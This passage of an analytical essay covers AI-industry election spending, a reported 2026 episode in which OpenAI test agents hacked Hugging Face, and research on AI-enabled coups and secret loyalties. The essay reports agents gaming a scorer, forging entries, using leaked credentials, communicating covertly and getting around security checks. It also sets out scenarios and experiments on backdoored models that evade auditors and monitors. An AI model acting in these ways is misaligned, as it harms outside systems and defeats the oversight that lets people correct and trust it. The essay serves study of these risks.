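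On 3 November, Andrews became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in South Carolina since 1998. Opposition to data centres may have helped her, but she had other advantages. Wilson and Adcox's *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* reports that Graham's nomination had split the Republican Party, and that supporters of a defeated rival urged Republicans to write in his name. The AI industry was also not alone in backing Graham unsuccessfully. CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* reports that the main Republican super PAC spent $5 million on Graham in October.

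In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation, backed a Democrat and Public First backed a Republican, the reverse of what an outsider might expect. Public First spent about $1.6 million supporting Scott Singer and attacking another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Leading the Future spent over $300,000 during the primaries supporting the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November.

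### What the money bought

At least 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But a committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Such a win rate can be misleading. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half its money went to losing candidates.

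Donors may not get the policies they want even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Political scientists would not have expected the general-election spending to have much effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. Advertising may do somewhat better, because *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that it does move votes, and more so in races below the presidency. The networks' concentration on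 primaries looks sensible, since there should be more room for persuasion when all the candidates belong to the same party and voters know less about many of them.

Donors might also hope to influence politicians directly. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed dozens of studies of votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the results, contributions had no significant effect or had the opposite of the effect donors would want. These studies can miss influence before a vote, such as when a committee drops a clause or never takes up a bill.

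There is better evidence that money buys access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors. The group told only a random subset of the offices that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others.

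Access is probably most useful for blocking policy changes. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources had only a modest advantage, while defenders of the status quo usually won. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made a similar point after the election when he said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His network can therefore block a federal law it dislikes with the support of a minority of senators. But its main aim, overriding state laws, also requires an act of Congress, and state legislatures can keep regulating AI until one passes.

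### Are the owners writing the rules?

*AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, by the economist Paul Krugman (2026), argues that a handful of billionaires already hold enormous wealth and political influence in America, and that this will make the harms of AI worse than they would have been in the more equal 1950s or 1960s. He describes concentrated wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour the rich, such as low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement. If he is right, owners of AI capital could use their profits to weaken the rules that limit those profits, and then have more to spend at the next election.

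The sums in 2026 were small compared with what these owners could afford. The two AI networks together spent less than Anthropic is contracted to pay SpaceX for three days of computing power. Fairshake spent $166 million, more than both networks combined, and Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. AI companies could therefore increase their political spending many times over if they decided it worked.

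The results give some support to a more hopeful view. Musk spent roughly $224 million helping Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly all the statewide races. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws that Colorado and California passed despite the industry's objections, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Krugman himself allows that AI may provoke a reaction against oligarchy.

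Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted in a story carried by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. That seems plausible for 2027, although general unhappiness with the Republicans makes it hard to tell how many votes AI changed. His prediction also depends on whether voters stay interested. A ban on a local data centre is easy to understand and campaign on. But few people will follow a dispute over who pays when an AI agent causes damage, so donors with access to officials have a better chance of getting their way on questions like that.

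The rivalry between the networks is also a limited check. Leading the Future and Public First disagree about safety rules, so each has a reason to expose and outspend the other. But both promote AI and depend largely on technology money. If a future Congress proposed a heavy tax on AI companies' profits, or a limit on what their executives could spend on elections, the donors on both sides might have the same interests. The opposition would then have to come from voters and from groups with much less money.

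## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, while the election campaigns were under way, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills on practice targets and did not want the serious damage they did. It learned what they had done a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

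OpenAI published its account of the break-in, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. For that investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

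### From a stuck task to a break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness can't be used to reach the string.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, intending to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. But some of the agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and from 8 July they used it as a message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over the next five days. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

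On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents got into the company's systems the next day. About 700 took part, including over 90% of those already established on the board. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The only customer content they had reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

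Over the following six days, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier, without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement.

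### What the agents were after

METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. About 60% mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the string. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings at the start and received full marks.

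OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, however. When METR counted every motive an agent mentioned, 97 of the 100 agents mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned getting solutions or records, either of which would have helped an agent pass. The counts are rough because METR used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the transcripts. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

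Many agents in METR's transcripts recognised that Hugging Face lay outside their assignment, and some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking, but the transcripts contradict the second claim. One agent noted that Hugging Face was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, considering this a form of manipulation. But no agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it.

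### What counts as an AI's own goal

OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the agents were pursuing an unintended goal, which meets half of the definition of autonomous-AI risk. But the phrase "goals of its own" could refer to anything from a bad habit to a secret plan.

A fault in training explains much of what happened. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. If a shortcut earns the reward, the model learns to take shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had reinforced this. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, submitted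 a copy and received a high reward.

OpenAI illustrates reward hacking with an older program that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the course. That habit also came from training. But a goal that comes from training can still be the system's own. All of a trained system's goals come from its training in some way, including any that might one day lead it to seize power. People get many of their goals from their upbringing, and we still consider those goals their own. Asking how long a goal lasts and how much the system will do to achieve it is more useful than asking where the goal came from.

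There is little evidence that the agents had an aim that would have lasted from task to task. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. If the model had a fixed aim, its behavior should not depend so heavily on the setup, unless it was hiding that aim. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it doesn't show which part of the setup made the difference. A simple prohibition may not be enough to prevent such attacks, since Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* cites earlier METR research in which telling a model not to cheat had a negligible effect.

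The agents hid things, but mostly from software. At least 7% of the transcripts contained forged entries, all of them small tests of a technique for deceiving the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. The agents also made no effort to disguise their written reasoning, where a system with a secret plan would have had the most to hide. When Hugging Face cut them off, some waited for the service to come back.

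But OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also stopped at 13 July, so it does not explain why agents went on to break into OpenAI's own cluster.

Training on shortcuts doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because many were no longer working only for their own score. They shared discoveries that were of no use to them, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that the benefit to the others justified it. Agents also took orders from other agents they didn't know. OpenAI describes one that held back because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first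 treated this as permission. The company thinks the habit of unauthorised communication began with training exercises where it had let agents cooperate.

The agents' goal was therefore something between a reflex and a lasting aim. Nobody had trained them to serve a collective of hackers, and none of them started out doing so. The shared project formed within a day or two and seems to have lasted about as long as the runs.

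The break-in bears on the argument that almost any long-term goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stay in operation. Of the 100 agents, 66 expressed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for many purposes. A goal as small as passing a test was enough to produce this interest. But the argument also implies that a system will protect itself, and some of these agents knowingly risked ending their own runs. This may be because most of the agents were copies of a single model working on similar tasks, so the project lost little when one stopped. If so, the group may be a better unit to study than the individual agent.

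The agents' behavior fits the other half of the definition, resistance to correction, less well. Agents often tried to get around automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI had also rebuilt the shared service in early July, after agents overloaded it, and the new agents were communicating through it again almost immediately. But the agent that started the main board didn't know about the earlier agents and had found the same opening independently, so it wasn't defying the repair. The attack ended after many of the runs stopped and Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials. Nobody had to overpower the agents, and dismissing Sam Altman would not have affected them.

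### Other incidents

Agents from other companies have misbehaved in this way too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases, in which agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR adds that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. A flaw in one model would not explain incidents at so many companies. Any developer could accidentally create the four conditions that Infosecurity Magazine says invite such behaviour: a task that is very hard or impossible, success defined only by the final answer, a wide choice of tools, and scoring that does not penalise harm to outsiders.

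In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent got into a portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Its task, collecting public data on health, had nothing to do with hacking. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed three government websites and opened private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack itself minor and was much angrier about how long OpenAI had taken to tell him.

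### The company's choices

The agents chose to attack Hugging Face while working under conditions set by OpenAI. The company ran the tests with reduced safeguards because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to do so, but this was no reason to leave the agents unmonitored. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious plans. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

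OpenAI had other warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance, so OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reports that outside investigators found OpenAI's agents had used two compromised user accounts to probe Hugging Face weeks before the main attack.

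Formal checks on OpenAI's management were of limited use here. The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release did not help, because most of the attack came from a research model that the company never planned to release. The foundation's safety committee could have required precautions, but only if it had known that the tests needed them.

OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly once it had made the connection, but it was slower to tell the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from government documents tabled in November. OpenAI noted the breach on 12 August and waited until 10 September to report it, in an email to a public inbox. The government then took nine more days to pass the news to Prime Minister Albanese's office. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman in early September, about a week before the government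 received formal notice. Altman later admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's.

The public may still not know about most such events. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its foundation. According to his complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary and that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí,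 reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

This discretion is a modest form of owner control, because the company that builds an AI system also decides how much outsiders learn about the system's misconduct. METR praised OpenAI's openness and took no payment for its investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

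### Does autonomy excuse the owner?

Talk of "rogue agents" can make a company sound like a bystander. If the agents decided to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI can claim that its own software surprised it, much as it surprised Hugging Face. According to this objection, the language of autonomy makes a familiar kind of corporate negligence look like a new danger that no one controls.

American officials have not accepted that excuse. A coalition of state attorneys general blames OpenAI for failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly, in a statement reproduced in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition wrongly says that OpenAI had released the model, but its complaint about testing doesn't depend on that. California alleges that the threat was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled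 the public about safety, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC's. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Those penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

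In Australia, however, the objection has proved correct so far. In September Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). By November the answer was that the agent had broken no existing law. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics does not expect the company to face any consequences.

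The reply is that whoever chose an act isn't necessarily the one who must answer for it. A farmer whose bull gets through a broken fence may have to pay for the crops it damages, even though the bull chose where to go. Australia's government wants its criminal law to work similarly. It has accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence, alongside new safety and reporting duties, for a company that develops a harmful AI model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they hadn't known the computer was dangerous.

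The agents' conduct and the company's choices need different repairs, so blaming only the company would also be a mistake. OpenAI can make escapes harder by isolating its tests better and watching them more closely. To change what agents do when they find a security gap, it has to change their training, for example by rewarding them for reporting that a task is impossible. It says it is doing both, and it paused some of its training in the meantime. California alleges in its complaint that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. The company allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in.

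Heavier penalties could also give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents and disclose less, if they expect to be punished for every incident they disclose. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. Australia's review tries to address the problem by giving companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach in August.

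## A company head who uses AI to seize power

Fines and reporting duties work only on a company that has to obey the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person could use advanced AI to overthrow a government, even in an established democracy. The authors think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials. They have in mind AI that would surpass top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and could run robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. They acknowledged in April 2025 that existing systems were far from this capable.

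In one scenario, a company's AI systems take over its AI research, and progress accelerates. The systems then automate other kinds of work, replace all the company's employees and invent years' worth of technology in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones and uses them against key military and government officials. The chief executive then claims to be acting head of state, while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

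Davidson puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a personal judgement about all such coups, and those led by company heads would account for only part of the 10%.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the dictator loses power. OpenAI's board faced a small version of this problem when it fired Sam Altman and the company's employees threatened to follow him.

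In *46* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. A plotter has to make them expect the coup to succeed, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory, which soldiers believe when they see no one resisting. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest this way if the other soldiers don't know how many of their number oppose the coup. But the new rulers still need people's cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

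AI labour could remove this check. A robot soldier's obedience doesn't depend on which side seems to be winning, and it will fire on a crowd unless somebody has trained it to refuse. AI systems could also do the work of officials who resign and workers who strike. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

This argument depends on very advanced technology. A company that replaced all its programmers with software would still need people to make its chips and run its power stations. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but acknowledges that robots must improve significantly before they can match humans at every task. Until then, if enough electricians refused to cooperate, a company head trying to seize power could lose the AI workforce too.

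### A workforce loyal to one leader

The first of three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because people will press for systems that follow laws and ethical norms as well as orders. But leaders have legitimate authority and can find respectable reasons for wanting obedience. In one example, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, which might include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model.

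An army has to satisfy more people than a company does before it gives machines such orders. But Forethought imagines a military crisis in which officials rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority if the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order.

A company head has more freedom, because few outsiders have a say in how a company sets up its internal systems. The board could object if it knew. Forethought proposes training a company's AI systems to refuse to help executives undermine oversight by directors or shareholders. Such training would be more useful at OpenAI or Anthropic than at SpaceX, whose directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk.

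### Secret loyalties passed to later models

No army would knowingly buy robots that obeyed the head of the company that made them, so the robots' loyalty would have to be secret. In Forethought's main illustration of secret loyalty, a fictional leader called Dr Nathan Reeves takes charge of a US government project in 2030, after it has absorbed all frontier AI development. He doesn't own the project, but a company head could use the same method.

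Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, he orders these systems to make every later model secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty because his project's AI is far better than theirs. The army buys drones, tanks and communication networks based on his models. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

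Reeves first needs AI systems that openly obey him, because they let him plant the secret loyalty without a human accomplice. By the time the army inspects a robot, the loyalty may have been passed down through several generations of systems, and the systems that designed the robot may have worked on getting it past the inspection.

In 2025 Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it required so much technical work. AI systems have since taken over a good deal of that work. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week. People read about 50 of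 these, or roughly one in every million records the monitors examine.

These figures don't mean that an executive could already do what Reeves does. Pistillo and colleagues say that humans still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. An executive would also have to get the order past the automated monitors, or corrupt them too. But one of the better protections against such an order used to be that an employee might come across it by chance, and that would now be unlikely.

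### Experiments on hidden loyalties

Researchers have begun building secret loyalties into AI models to see whether auditors can find them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen, a freely downloadable model, to favour a particular politician in one situation. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, for instance through political violence or sabotage. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

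The researchers trained the models on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the model showed the loyal behaviour. In others, it refused because the user's views were not extreme or would have helped a different politician. These refusals taught the model when not to show the loyalty. In new conversations that met the conditions for the loyalty, all three models showed it about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the required condition was missing, and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

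Lamerton and Roger then tested five ways of finding the loyalty by talking to the model, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. All five always failed when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician, the highest success rate was 17%, from asking the middle-sized model directly.

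An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the trigger did better, drawing out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model had given loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before this training, so the auditor could easily have flagged a model without the training.

An auditor could test every combination of politician and trigger on a list, but could not list every possible trigger. Testing 50 politicians with 100 triggers, at 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, which a large company could afford.

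Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had another AI model rate 100 samples from each mixture. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples that the model rated most worrying were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, only one of the three samples rated most worrying was. These numbers are tiny, but one suspicious conversation might be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to disguise the data.

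This defence also requires someone independent of the plotter to see the data and run the check. *a research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too. It cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter, with side effects too small for testing to detect.

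Auditors with access to a model's internals may do better than those who can only talk to it. Lamerton and Roger didn't test this, but they cite earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity exposed another kind of planted behaviour.

Their models are much more limited than Reeves's. They give dangerous encouragement in one kind of conversation and make no plans of their own. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes such loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. Lamerton and Roger's models are near the low end of both scales. To help with a coup, a model would have to recognise opportunities nobody had described to it and choose suitable actions. Whether current methods can produce such a model is still an open question.

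In the nearest case outside a laboratory, a frontier model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions (Kwon et al., *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*). This gave that person undue influence over the answers, but it was far less serious than a plan to put them in power.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

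The remaining risk factor in Forethought's report is that a few people might have much stronger AI than everyone else. This could happen if the number of leading developers shrinks, because training costs keep rising or a government merges the projects. The first company to automate its research might also widen its lead over its rivals. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

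Access could also narrow within a company. Developers may restrict their most dangerous models for good safety reasons, while the chief executive demands an exception, citing productivity. If AI systems replace the researchers, fewer employees will need access. A model secretly loyal to the company's leader could also deliberately perform badly in tests, so that outsiders underestimate the leader's AI capabilities.

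A leader with exclusive access could hack an army's autonomous weapons, or design new weapons without human engineers who might report it. An army that still relied on human soldiers might be vulnerable too. In one scenario, officers plotting a coup hack the AI adviser that most of their colleagues use, and use it to tell them that the coup already has broad support. The hacked adviser would serve the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station.

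*how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos makes coups by hacking look much closer. Mythos can find and exploit software weaknesses at scale without human help. But hacking ability alone would not let a plotter take over an army's weapons. The army would also have to depend on large numbers of autonomous weapons with weaknesses that its own experts, using similar AI, had failed to find and repair.

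### The two paths compared

Davidson and his co-authors see their argument as closely related to the standard argument that AI could take over. In both, someone develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, but in theirs a small group controls the AI, while in the standard argument the AI has power-seeking goals of its own. Adding the intermediate steps from the Reeves scenario shows where the two scenarios diverge.

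| Step | Takeover by a company head | Takeover by an autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds AI that surpasses human experts | The same |
| Goal | The AI obeys the company head | The AI has a goal that nobody intended |
| Inheritance | It trains later models to be secretly loyal to the head | It trains later models to share its own hidden goal |
| Adoption | Governments and armies come to depend on these models | The same |
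| Seizure | The models take control for the head | The models take control for themselves |

Inheritance is the most important step the two paths share. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned AI agent corrupts the training of its successors and sabotages the tests that might reveal this. Reeves's systems do the same on his orders. *AI Integrity* (2026), which compares the actors who might tamper with a model, lists direct access to the training data and infrastructure as the point of entry for both human insiders and misaligned AI. Requiring several people to approve every change to the training process would therefore obstruct both.

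Both paths also need alignment methods that work reasonably well. An executive has to make one generation of models loyal and trust it to make the next generation loyal too. A misaligned AI system similarly has to pass its goal on to its successor, because a successor with a different goal would be a competitor.

The two paths differ in where the hidden goal comes from. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes goals that an attacker inserts from those that emerge by accident in training. An attacker has to give orders, write code or prepare data, any of which might leave evidence, while an accidental goal may leave none. Lamerton and Roger's monitor could find harmful conversations because somebody had put them there. It might not have flagged an ordinary training exercise in which a model happened to learn to cheat.

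Deterrence also works differently. According to *AI Integrity*, an insider caught tampering with a model faces criminal prosecution, while a misaligned AI faces retraining, modification or shutdown. Fear of prison might stop an executive from trying, but the threat of retraining would give an AI trying to preserve its goal more reason to hide it.

Secret loyalties make it harder to tell the two risks apart by whether the AI stops on its leader's orders. If a loyal model waits for orders, the police can end the plot by arresting the leader, but a model that decides for itself how to serve the leader may respond to the arrest by attacking the police. Such a model would still serve a human's interests, but the authorities would have to deal with it like an autonomous AI.

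### Rivals and governments

Rival developers are the most obvious obstacle to a coup by a company head. Their AI could inspect the company's models for hidden loyalties, and their robots could make up part of the army. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when one project is far ahead, but still serious with several equal competitors, because a coup may require only a small part of the armed forces. In AXRP's interview, Davidson suggests that 10% of the AI systems might be enough if the other 90% took no action in a constitutional crisis.

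That condition is hard to meet, however. Other companies' systems, and the soldiers working with them, would have to stay passive while the plotter's robots surrounded the government. Faster research makes a three-month lead more valuable, but it doesn't lengthen the lead if rivals speed up too. A company head would have to use the lead to take control of a country within those three months. Writing software that quickly might be possible, but building factories and an army would be much harder.

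Governments would also notice the factories. Forethought argues that AI could make a military build-up faster and more secret than ever, because no human workers would need to know about it. But the company in its drone scenario raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base, which would be hard to hide. A government worried enough to break up the company could cut off its electricity or arrest its chief executive before the drones were ready.

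The government might still act too late, since every step before the drones is lawful. A company may replace its staff, raise money and build robots, and Forethought notes that even inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal. Officials might also hesitate to close a company if its AI systems ran their departments. Reeves's method is more plausible for a company head than the drone army, because the government itself buys and deploys the machines that later turn on it. The government could defend against this fairly cheaply by buying the machines from several independent developers, provided those developers had not used the same company's AI to design them.

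A strong reaction by the state could also move the danger from companies to the government. A participant in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, imagines political leaders responding to the threat by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Davidson thinks that established democracies are much less secure against a head of state who gradually removes the limits on his own power than against a military coup. Reeves's government job reflects this concern. A single national project would take control of AI from company heads and give it to someone with an official claim to command the army.

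### The leader has to trust the AI

A company head who tried any of this would have to rely completely on the AI to seize power, and couldn't easily ask people to monitor it because most of them would oppose the plot. One participant in the discussion argues that such an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. OpenAI had human security staff and still didn't trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. A company head who had replaced such staff with AI would have to rely on the systems under suspicion to investigate themselves.

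Preparing for a coup would also make AI systems more dangerous. Another participant points out that the plotter would train them to hide their loyalties and outwit auditors, would get one company's AI into the army, and would carry out plans that nobody else had checked and the plotter didn't fully understand. A system with a goal of its own could use all of this against the plotter. It might also encourage ambitious people to seize power, since its influence would grow with theirs.

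Fear that the AI would turn on them might deter some executives, but Forethought worries about a system that only pretends to be loyal. The executive would see nothing to fear, and the coup might succeed for a while before the AI took over.

One participant suggests that if AI systems captured a country and handed it to their leader, that would be strong evidence that alignment was working, so a later AI takeover would be less likely. Another replies that a misaligned system might find a human ruler useful and keep one until it had more power. The second argument seems stronger. A loyal system and a patient disloyal one would both hand over the country, so the handover would be weak evidence of alignment. A society that had failed to prevent the coup would probably also have neglected the security measures and alignment audits that help prevent an AI takeover.

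Owner-control risk and autonomous-AI risk are therefore hard to separate in this scenario, because an owner who attempts a takeover makes an AI takeover more likely. Some precautions would help with both. Forethought suggests fitting autonomous weapons with a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This could stop a robot army whether it was serving Reeves or itself, as long as someone other than Reeves could also use the switch.

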